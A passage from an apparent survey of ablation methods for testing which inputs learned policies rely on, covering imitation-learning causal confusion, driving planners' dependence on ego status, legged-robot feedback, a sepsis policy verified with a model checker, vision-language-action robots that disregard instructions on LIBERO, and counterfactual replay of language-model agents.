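Recordings alone may not show which inputs caused the expert's actions. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the two inputs the expert really used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action. The irrelevant input, the previous action, shared 0.65 bits. De Haan and colleagues therefore test different sets of inputs by experiment:

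1. They write a mask G as a list of ones and zeros, one for each input, where zero hides the input.
2. They train a single network to imitate the expert, drawing a new random mask for each example. The network receives the masked inputs and the mask itself, so it can tell a hidden input from a reading of zero.
3. They choose a mask, let the network act with it for an episode and record the return.
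4. They fit a simple formula that predicts the return from the mask, giving each input its own weight. Inputs with higher weights are more likely to be visible in the next trial.
5. After enough trials, they fix the mask that the formula rates highest.

If an expert is available, the researchers can ask the expert questions instead of running the trials. They collect states by running the network under random masks, pick the states where its actions vary most from mask to mask, and ask the expert what to do there. They then choose the mask under which the network's actions best match the expert's answers.

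This network had inputs hidden throughout its training, like the image classifiers retrained with random patches missing. A single training run covers every possible mask, about a billion for 30 inputs. However, the formula in step 4 adds up separate effects, so it can't represent cases where either of two inputs is enough, like the label and display in the parcel example.

In Mountain Car and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Trials then removed the harm the symbol caused in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert questions did not help in these games, perhaps because agreement with the expert does not reliably predict the score.

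The method works best when each input represents one thing. When the researchers mixed Mountain Car's three inputs so that each contained part of the others, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert questions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the idea to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places during training. A standard imitation policy completed 89% of transfers with these cubes present. When they were removed, it still touched the red cube 87% of the time but completed 23% of transfers. A mask-trained version completed 96% with the extra cubes and 82% without them.

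Most of that improvement depended on finding a good mask. With a random mask, the new policy completed 48% of transfers without the extra cubes, and with every feature visible it completed only 2%. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the network had not trained with everything visible. The masking procedure is consistent with that explanation. It hid each of the 153,600 image features with probability one half, so nearly every training mask showed within a few hundred of 76,800 features, and the complete image was off-distribution for this network.

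Training the standard policy on scenes with one to six extra cubes, in varying places and colours, was simpler and worked even better. It raised the policy's success rate without the extra cubes to 91%, but it required new demonstrations.

### Copying the last action

Removing the brake light does not stop a policy from copying the previous action if it can infer that action another way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a "copycat" policy that repeats the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 99 steps and then sets off. Copying predicts 99 of the 100 actions correctly, but a car that drives this way never leaves the light.

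The paper proposes that copying arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the observation history reveals them. Two successive camera frames may be enough to reveal these actions, since they show how the car has just moved. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly recover past actions this way even when they don't receive them as input, and that copying can harm a policy even if history improves its overall performance. A researcher who masks only the record of past actions could therefore miss the copying.

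Most remedies make the past action harder to use. *Fighting Copycat Agents* trains the network against an opponent so that it learns to ignore the previous action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) changes the network's design. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an earlier driving system that hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues found that hiding inputs at random like this helped in some tasks but did worse than searching for the right mask.

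### Driving with blank cameras

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much the driving system VAD relies on its cameras and how much on "ego status", meaning data on the car's own motion, such as speed and acceleration. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers ran it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and compared its plans with the path the human driver took.

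The table gives averages over plans one, two and three seconds ahead. The last column is the percentage of plans that cross the edge of the road.

| Change to the inputs | Distance from the human's path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge crossed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
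| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its planned path moved only nine centimetres further from the human driver's. Blanking the images also raised the rates of collisions and road-edge crossings by half or more. A false speed reading degraded the path far more than blank images did. The low rate of edge crossings with a speed reading of zero is an artefact, because a car that plans to stand still can't leave the road.

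The comparison is not quite fair to VAD, because a blank image only removes information, while a false speed supplies wrong information. Any planner needs the car's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds. The errors suggest that VAD mostly extended the car's current motion. Changing the speed by half caused about half the error of setting it to zero. With a reading of 100 metres per second, the plan was wrong by 306 metres after three seconds, roughly the distance a car would cover at that speed. It is worrying that VAD followed this reading even though its cameras showed an ordinary street.

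VAD can use its cameras when it has no easier cue. Li and colleagues also tested a version trained without motion data. Blank images increased its average path error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. Its rate of road-edge crossings stayed at 3.8%, but this average hid two opposite changes. The rate rose from 9.1% to 17.6% on turns and fell from 3.1% to 1.7% on straight roads, where a blind policy that keeps going straight does well. (The paper's table has the labels for turns and straight roads the wrong way round, as its text and the overall averages show.)

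Much of the result comes from the benchmark, because about 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, for which continuing as before is usually correct. Li and colleagues trained a small network on motion data and a driving command such as "turn left", without images. Its average error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's. Even a rule that always continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, another leading system, without motion data.

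Replaying recorded drives also prevents mistakes from accumulating, since each new plan starts from where the human driver was. The recorded speed and acceleration reflect what the driver saw. For example, they change when the driver begins to brake for a pedestrian. If the policy were driving the car, they would reflect its own decisions instead. So the blank-camera test shows that VAD can stay close to a human's path on these recordings without camera images, but it doesn't show that VAD could drive a car without them.

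Li and colleagues also found that some systems appeared to plan without motion data but still received it in the part of the network that builds a map of the surroundings. Removing it there as well increased UniAD's error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres and VAD's from 0.72 to 1.25.

### Do newer driving systems still do this?

Some driving models rely heavily on motion data, at least on recorded drives. *PixelPilot* (2026) compares driving models that receive only images or only motion data. Two earlier models, OmniDrive and Imprompt-VLA, made much smaller errors with motion data alone than with images alone. The PixelPilot model, which plans a path and converts it to three dimensions in separate stages, did better with images alone (average error 0.71) than with motion data alone (0.90). How heavily a model relies on motion data therefore depends on its design as well as on the recordings.

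Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, also blame the design, particularly the early mixing of motion data with camera features. Their system makes one plan from the scene without motion data and another with it, then combines the two. They report that this greatly reduces the dependence on motion data. They also test the system in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator. A good score there is stronger evidence of driving ability than a match with a recording, but it does not by itself show which inputs the system relied on. Testing that requires blanking the cameras while the system drives.

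*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) adds an input instead of removing one, giving a front camera to planners that already receive privileged information about their surroundings. Most planners did slightly worse in the paper's own tests, while three of five improved on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real-world images. Because the planners already received much of the information a camera would provide, these results are weak evidence of how they would perform if they had to rely on one.

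Newer inputs can also reveal the path a model is supposed to predict. The Autoware Foundation's *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving model that receives cameras, 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion, a map and a selected route. In the test recordings, the route was reconstructed from where the car went, including the part the model has to predict. The developers accept that, because of this, their results cannot show that the route input improves accuracy. Their measured results also still come from recorded drives.

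### Nine kinds of feedback for a walking robot

A four-legged robot has less obvious cues to choose from. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained policies for a simulated robot to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. The policies received 64 numbers in nine groups:

- joint positions, joint velocities and joint torques
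- the direction of gravity relative to the body
- the body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity
- the positions of the feet and their contact with the ground

To rank the groups, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's responses as its inputs grow from a baseline to their real values. With a baseline of zero and 25 steps, the importance of input i at one moment is

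Gᵢ = Σⱼ | (xᵢ/25) Σₖ ∂Fⱼ(kx/25)/∂xᵢ |

Here x is the list of inputs, Fⱼ is the policy's j-th output, and k runs from 1 to 25. At each step, the derivative measures how fast the output changes with input i. The formula averages these derivatives, multiplies the average by the input's actual value, and adds up the absolute values of the results for all outputs. Yu and colleagues then subtracted the overall average, set negative scores to zero, and converted the totals into a percentage for each group.

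Like ablation, this method compares the real inputs with a baseline, but the robot keeps all its inputs while it moves. As with the obstacle gauges, zero is not a neutral baseline, because an input that is already zero always scores zero. A robot trotting straight ahead has almost no sideways velocity, so that input gets a low score even though it could be vital after a push. The direction of gravity is a vector of length one, so it can never actually be zero.

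Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total importance. The direction of gravity mattered most while the robot was rolling over after a fall, and joint positions did once it was standing. These four groups of inputs remained the main ones on ground with bumps of up to three centimetres and at gaits of one, two and five cycles per second.

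Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on only the most important groups. The table gives their average performance on five measures, such as speed and joint torque, relative to policies with all nine groups.

| Skill | Feedback kept | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity | 94.7% |
| Trotting | Joint positions, gravity, linear velocity | 99.1% |
| Bounding | Joint positions, gravity, linear and angular velocity | 93.7% |

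Policies trained on the five less important groups reached only 11.7% of the full policies' forward speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. Their heading accuracy was 57.3%, little better than the score of about 50% that moving in random directions would give. A policy with only these groups could learn to get up about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

The selected sensors are enough for these skills in simulation. It is less certain how much selecting them helped, because the policies with fewer inputs also started training episodes from hand-designed poses, while those with all the inputs started from random ones. Training both from the same poses would isolate the effect of the selection.

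Some inputs probably scored low because they overlap with others. For example, the positions of the feet relative to the body can be calculated from the joint positions. Foot contact also scored low, but the trotting and bounding policies received a clock signal that marked the phase of each stride and was correlated with contact. The researchers left the clock out of the ranking. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding. Contact sensors might matter more on soft or muddy ground, where a foot may land early or late.

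### Calculating survival exactly

The closed-loop tests so far estimate success by running episodes, which leaves some error due to chance. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) avoids this error by calculating the outcome. The policy treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by choosing doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The patients come from ICU-Sepsis, a model fitted to about 17,000 hospital records. The model has 716 patient conditions, each described by 47 measurements, and gives the probability of moving from one condition to another after each of 25 treatments.

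Because the policy always chooses the same treatment for the same condition, these probabilities fully determine a patient's chance of survival. If p(s) is the chance of surviving from condition s, then

p(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) p(s′)

where π(s) is the chosen treatment and T is the probability that it leads to condition s′. The value of p is 1 for survival and 0 for death. A program called a model checker solves these equations for all conditions together.

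In Gross's small example of such a model, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a second condition, from which 80% survive, so the overall probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Another treatment leads to the second condition with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If removing a measurement made the policy switch from the first treatment to the second, the measured effect would be a drop in survival probability of exactly 0.54.

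Gross removes a measurement from the real policy by setting all the network's connections from that input to zero, then calculates survival again. The calculation is exact, so it has no sampling error, and it includes every later consequence of a changed treatment. Simulating 10,000 patients for each version would give the difference in survival a standard error of about half a percentage point, which could hide small effects.

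The complete policy gives a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest possible in this model. The lowest possible is 63.3%, so removing inputs can lower survival by at most about 24 percentage points. Removing the fluid dose from the previous four hours had by far the largest effect. Gross also shuffled each measurement between conditions and recorded how the chosen treatments changed. The previous dose ranked first in 93.4% of conditions.

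Gross concludes that the policy relies almost entirely on past doses instead of the patient's condition. This would resemble the copying seen in driving policies, and the policy could fail wherever doses and conditions are related differently. But the previous dose ranking first doesn't show that the other 46 measurements matter little. Removing all 46 while keeping the previous dose would test that, and the model checker could calculate the result exactly.

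Cutting an input's connections is the same as always setting it to zero, which isn't a neutral replacement even when the results are calculated exactly. The policy learned from only 716 patient descriptions, so the altered descriptions are probably unlike any it has encountered. The exact calculation also doesn't correct errors in the patient model, which reduces patients to a limited set of conditions and reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012. The survival figures are exact only for that model, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

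## Do robots given written instructions use them?

Vision-language-action models, the robot policies that take a written instruction, usually start as networks already trained on images and text. Developers then train them on recorded robot demonstrations so that the robot will pick up whichever object the instruction names. But if each scene in the demonstrations always comes with the same instruction, the robot can learn what to do from the scene alone.

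Most tests of this problem use LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks from earlier sections. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (or LIBERO-10), have ten tasks each. In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene belongs to one task, so a policy can identify the task from the images alone. In Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, and only the instruction shows whether a bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score well by repeating movements it learned in training.

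Researchers have removed or changed the instruction in five main ways.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blank text | Whether the policy can manage without the instruction | Whether a failure comes from lost information or unfamiliar input |
| Nonsense text | Whether the policy needs meaningful words | The same question, since random letters are also unfamiliar |
| An instruction naming another object | Whether the words change where the robot goes | Whether the robot finds the object or remembers its usual place |
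| Reworded instruction | Whether the policy copes with new wording | Whether it copes by understanding the text or by ignoring it |
| Training without language | Whether the task requires an instruction | What a policy trained with instructions relies on |

### Blank, reworded and nonsense text

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed about the same on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite. The researchers concluded that this policy behaves much like one with no language input, except in long tasks that need more guidance.

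Fei and colleagues had run this test because rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm. Averaged over ten policies, it lowered success by 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change to the text, images, objects or robot. A language model had produced the new wordings, and some were very odd, such as a request to push a plate that began "propel the flat surface used for holding food". A policy that follows paraphrased instructions and a policy that ignores all text would both do well with reworded instructions. The researchers therefore also named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

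Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the policies ignore their instructions is broader than the rewording results support. When the instructions were reworded and the scene stayed the same, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%, but the original OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, which could not have happened if it ignored the text.

LIBERO-PRO describes tests of a robot trained to put salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made nearly the same movement as usual. When they restored the instruction but removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space where the bottle normally stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

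The nonsense test suggests that the words hardly mattered for this task. The missing-bottle test shows only that the robot did not need to see its target. It could have retrieved the usual location from the instruction, the rest of the scene or both. The tests are individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often this behaviour occurs.

Tests like these work only if the new text reaches the policy. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's published code failed to deliver it in the benchmark's reworded-instruction and changed-task tests. The code took the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contained the original wording, but judged success by the new goal. Even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed the changed tasks. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the error. If the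 nonsense-text demonstrations used the same code, the robot received its normal instruction and would be expected to move as usual.

Chen and colleagues corrected the error and repeated the tests. Depending on the suite, π0.5 succeeded in 90.8% to 99.0% of episodes with reworded instructions and 11.0% to 53.0% with changed tasks. To check that the changed tasks were possible, they also wrote a program that read the object's name from the delivered text and had the location of everything in the scene. It succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes on the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. So the error does not explain π0.5's trouble with new instructions.

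### The same blank text with different policies

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave blank instructions to five vision-language-action models. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of episodes, π0.5 in 31.6%, and the smaller SmolVLA in none. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also tested policies without instructions.

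The table gives each policy's success rate, in percent, without an instruction. In cells with two figures, the left is from Fang and colleagues and the right is from Grant and colleagues. With the correct instruction, every policy succeeded at least 83% of the time on the suites listed for it.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 / 58.0 | 98.2 / 96.0 | 10.0 / 12.0 | 85.0 / – |
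| π0.5 | 68.2 / 55.0 | 56.6 / 31.6 | 10.2 / 5.8 | 71.6 / 56.6 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| X-VLA | 48.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | – | 70.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | – | 0.0 | – | – |

No policy exceeded 12% on Goal. A robot that always did the same task would score 10% on Goal's ten tasks, so these results are about what we would expect from policies that had lost their only clue to the task. They conflict with the LIBERO-Plus finding that OpenVLA-OFT did much worse only on Long. I find the Goal result more convincing because two studies found that OpenVLA-OFT did worst there, and Goal is the suite where it clearly needs an instruction.

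The size of the effect is less certain. The two figures for π0.5 on the Object suite differ by 25 points. In their π0.5 tests, Grant and colleagues started all 50 episodes of each task from the same arrangement, so their 500 episodes per suite cover only ten starting arrangements.

When told not to do the task, π0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. This shows that the policy did not respond to "not", but it may still have used the rest of the sentence, which named the right object. Demonstrations of completed tasks do little to teach a policy what "not" means.

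A simple probe of the networks' internal states could still identify the type of prompt, such as correct, blank or negated, with over 99% accuracy. This is limited evidence of understanding, because telling blank text from a sentence requires no information about the object. Jiang and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which probes had to identify the named object.

### Does a fall to zero show reliance?

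SmolVLA failed in all 500 episodes. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the correct instruction and in none with a blank, one-token or irrelevant prompt. These results do not prove that it relies on the instruction, since it could have failed either from losing information about the target or because the altered prompts were unlike anything in its training. Blank text does not disable every policy of this design. A SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82.0% of easy tasks with a blank prompt and 85.0% with the correct one.

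A good control is an ordinary instruction for a different object in the same scene. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran this test and recorded where the gripper first closed. In 167 of 200 episodes, SmolVLA went to the location for the scene's usual task. The policy never succeeded without an instruction, but the object named in the instruction mostly didn't affect where it went. The two studies may have used different trained copies of SmolVLA, but together they suggest that in these scenes it depends more on receiving a familiar kind of sentence than on the sentence's content.

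Another control is to supply the missing information in a different way. Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank and edited the network's activity at the positions where the instruction would have been. This restored the choice of goal in four of the five models, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it. If the blank text had only put the network into an unfamiliar state, an edit for the wrong task might have helped too, so the result suggests that missing goal information causes at least some of the failures.

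Leaving some instructions blank during training, as researchers have done with masked images, would also make it easier to attribute a failure to missing information.

Fang and colleagues have indirect evidence that giving a policy blank text is not the same as having a policy that uses no language. They tried to make robots follow instructions better by exaggerating the effect of the text on each action:

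a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the action predicted with the instruction, a₀ is the action predicted without it, and an ω above 1 strengthens the instruction's effect. π0.5 touched the correct object 9.7 percentage points more often when a₀ came from running π0.5 without text, and 15.5 points more often when a₀ came from a separate policy trained without language.

### Training without language

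*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with and without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, average success was 47.8% with language and 44.6% without it. On LIBERO, a policy trained without language succeeded in 90.2% of Spatial episodes, 99.6% of Object episodes and 86.0% of Long episodes. It succeeded in only 9.8% of Goal episodes, compared with 97.4% for the policy trained with language.

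Like other retraining tests, this one shows what the task requires but not what a policy trained with instructions uses. A policy can do the Object suite almost perfectly without language, yet giving π0.5 blank text lowered its success rate to between 31.6% and 56.6%.

Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of policy on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of recorded robot movements. The errors in predicted actions were fairly close, at 0.08 with language and 0.13 without. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, the policy trained with language succeeded 55.2% of the time, while the policy trained without it almost never succeeded. As with the driving policies, policies with similar errors on recordings differed greatly in performance.

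### When the words and the image disagree

Removing the image while keeping the instruction tests how much a policy relies on the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on short movements, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. They then changed the image while holding the instruction and the readings of the robot's own state fixed. The table shows how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction, over 100 cases per condition. It also gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and demonstrated movements, where 1 means they point the same way.

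| Image | Instructed direction (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The one recorded with the movement | 98 | 0.95 |
| None | 63 | 0.16 |
| An unrelated view of the same scene | 66 | 0.37 |
| One recorded during the opposite movement | 35 | 0.03 |

Choosing between the two directions at random would give 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The policy's 35% with a conflicting image is three standard errors below that, so the image pulled the movement away from the instruction. A reaction to blank input can't explain this result because the conflicting image came from a real recording. The test covers only one small policy and its predicted movements, not completed tasks.

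In tests on complete tasks, Fang and colleagues gave robots new but feasible instructions that conflicted with the usual tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in 4.7% of episodes and the object from the scene's usual task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill, because the new tasks included unfamiliar objects. The researchers therefore removed the usual target from one set of scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over three policies, contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could do more of the new tasks than they had at first, but they had been going to the usual target instead.

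So far, the images seem to influence the robot more than the instruction does. Zhang and colleagues found policies in which the instruction dominates, though it doesn't lead the robot to the right object. In the Object suite's demonstrations, each target is always in roughly the same place. The researchers kept a scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, one that wasn't in its usual place, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

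| Policy | Episodes | Location for the scene's usual task | Named object's usual place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene. The three π policies responded to the new instruction by going to where the named object had stood in training, even though a different object was there now and the cameras showed the named object elsewhere.

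Moving the object without changing the instruction would not have separated these two errors, because both the scene and the instruction would still have led a policy to the target's old location. When the researchers swapped the target with another object, the five policies other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the target. π0.5 found the target in 42 of 200 episodes.

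### How both failures can be true

At least three rules fit most LIBERO demonstrations equally well. A robot can go to the location associated with the scene, go to the named object's usual place, or find the named object in the image and reach for it. These rules lead to the same location during training, so a high score on the original tasks can't show which one the robot has learned.

Lian and colleagues express part of this problem as a bound on information:

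I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction ℓ can reveal about the action a once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero and the instruction adds no information about the action. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, as in Goal, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

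Lian and colleagues argue that this leads policies to ignore language. But the bound describes the data and doesn't determine which of two redundant cues a network will learn. Chen and colleagues point out that the instruction also identifies the task by itself, so a network can learn to link each instruction to a familiar movement instead.

This helps explain why blank text affects some policies more than others. A robot that goes to the scene's usual location doesn't need the instruction, but one that uses the instruction to recall a location does. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene and keeps nearly all its success without an instruction, while π0 follows the instruction and loses most of its success. Blank text would also stop a robot that looks for the named object, so a large drop doesn't show whether a policy connects words to what it sees or only recalls a location.

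One policy can also combine these rules. In π0.5, the part that generates movements receives the instruction directly and also through the image tokens, which combine visual information with the text. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately in the scenes with swapped objects. By a stricter count than the one above, the unaltered policy reached the moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image tokens lowered this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The instruction was helping the robot find the moved object through the image tokens, while the direct route was sending it to the old location.

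In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, because both routes led to it. This helps explain why blocking the instruction tokens did little harm to π0.5 in the earlier token experiment, which left the route through the image open.

Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture when they labelled 381 of π0.5's attempts at altered tasks. The robot did the original task in 52% of them, did a different task from its training in 15%, and did what the new situation required, or came close, in 27%. The switches to a different trained task show that the instruction had an effect, even though the robot did the wrong thing. The researchers chose these alterations to expose failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often π0.5 fails in normal use.

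The robot still used its cameras to guide its movements. When the researchers moved a target by 10 centimetres, the robot adjusted correctly in 25 of 30 attempts. They then swapped two objects and slightly shifted the one that now stood in the target's old place. In all nine attempts, the robot chose that object instead of the one named in the instruction, then used vision to adjust its reach.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined where in the network the instruction affects the action. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-10, using synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, names of absent objects and blank text. They then estimated how much the error in the predicted movement would change if they copied a layer's activity from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered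 one.

Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded strongly to reversed directions and blank text but only weakly to the names of absent objects. The effect was concentrated in the early layers of GR00T's movement-generating part, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5's. The researchers checked these estimates by copying the activity in selected layers. The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, and they had opposite signs for reversed directions in π0.5, so the locations for π0.5 are uncertain.

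The study also measured every error against the original demonstration. If "left" in the instruction was changed to "right" and the robot correctly moved right, that would count as an error, just as a confused movement would. The results therefore show that the instruction influences the action, but not that the policy interprets it correctly.

If redundant cues in training cause these shortcuts, demonstrations that separate the cues should make the shortcuts less common. Chen and colleagues added mirrored or shifted scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on each original and its altered version together. The success rate of π0.5 with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a physical robot arm, with 400 demonstrations per policy, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

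The altered scenes must also look different enough for the policy to select the right movement. An early version mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Using one instruction in several scenes makes it harder for a policy to link the words to a fixed place. The training data also needs several instructions for the same scene, to discourage the policy from choosing a task from the scene alone. *RoboFollow* (2026) uses scenes where the robot needs the instruction to identify the task, and scores what the robot tries to do separately from how well it does it. Policies trained for this benchmark still did much worse after small changes to the scene or the wording. The study did not test training on more varied layouts, though Chen and colleagues' results suggest this would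 be worth trying.

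## How is the method applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its next step, such as a web search, a command or a final answer. Its observation is a text that begins with the instructions. Each turn adds the agent's reasoning, the tool it called and the tool's output. In an ablation, researchers delete or edit part of this text and let the agent continue.

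In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) lists what a researcher can do at a step of a recorded run: replace a tool's output, edit the earlier text, force a different action, swap in another model, or change nothing and let the agent choose again. The last option measures how much the outcome depends on chance at that step, but the result can be misleading. Suppose an agent failed because of a choice at step 5 that goes wrong half the time. Rerunning from step 2 also repeats the choice at step 5, so step 2 seems to matter even if it was irrelevant. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which choosing again can still make the run succeed. The paper tests this rule only on small artificial models with known answers.

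Nearly every experiment of this kind has two difficulties. The deleted content may still appear elsewhere in the text, and two runs can differ even without an edit because the agent samples its words at random.

### What the agent has already written down

Suppose an agent reads a web page and writes in its notes that a museum opened in 1912. If a researcher then deletes the page, the date is still in the notes. As with the robots that remembered a hidden object, a small effect on the agent's behavior would not show that the page was unimportant. To remove the information, the researcher has to edit the notes too, or restart the agent from just before it read the page.

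The method can also test how an agent relies on its own earlier text. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether the shorter text explained the gain, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In a smaller set of conversations, the short and long replacements raised scores by 0.069 and 0.068, so length made almost no difference.

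The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure may overstate the effect of the replacements, because each conversation got about six attempts and some bad results would have improved if rerun without edits. To check for this, the researchers also reran some conversations from one model unedited, and the edited versions still improved more on average.

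### The same run with and without an edit

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The Gumbel-max method separates the probabilities from the luck. It gives every possible token t a random number u from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest score:

score(t) = ln p(t) + u(t)

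This selects each token with exactly the right probability. Because the random numbers don't depend on the text, a researcher can save them and reuse them after editing the text.

Suppose a search agent must either search again or answer. It searches with probability 0.6, and deleting an old web page lowers this to 0.5. The table shows one draw of the noise.

| Next step | Noise | Original probability | Original score | Edited probability | Edited score |
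|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.42 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

The agent searched in the original run, and with the same random noise it would have answered if the page had been deleted. Over many draws of the noise, it searches both with and without the page 50% of the time, answers in both cases 40% of the time, and switches from searching to answering when the page is deleted 10% of the time. If each version gets its own noise instead, the two choices differ in 50% of pairs, but they would differ in 48% even if the deletion had no effect.

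Averaging many runs with fresh noise gives the same 10-point effect, but less precisely. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points with fresh noise and 3 with shared noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports a similar saving in samples when comparing different models. Shared noise also lets us answer questions about one particular run, which we can't do with fresh runs.

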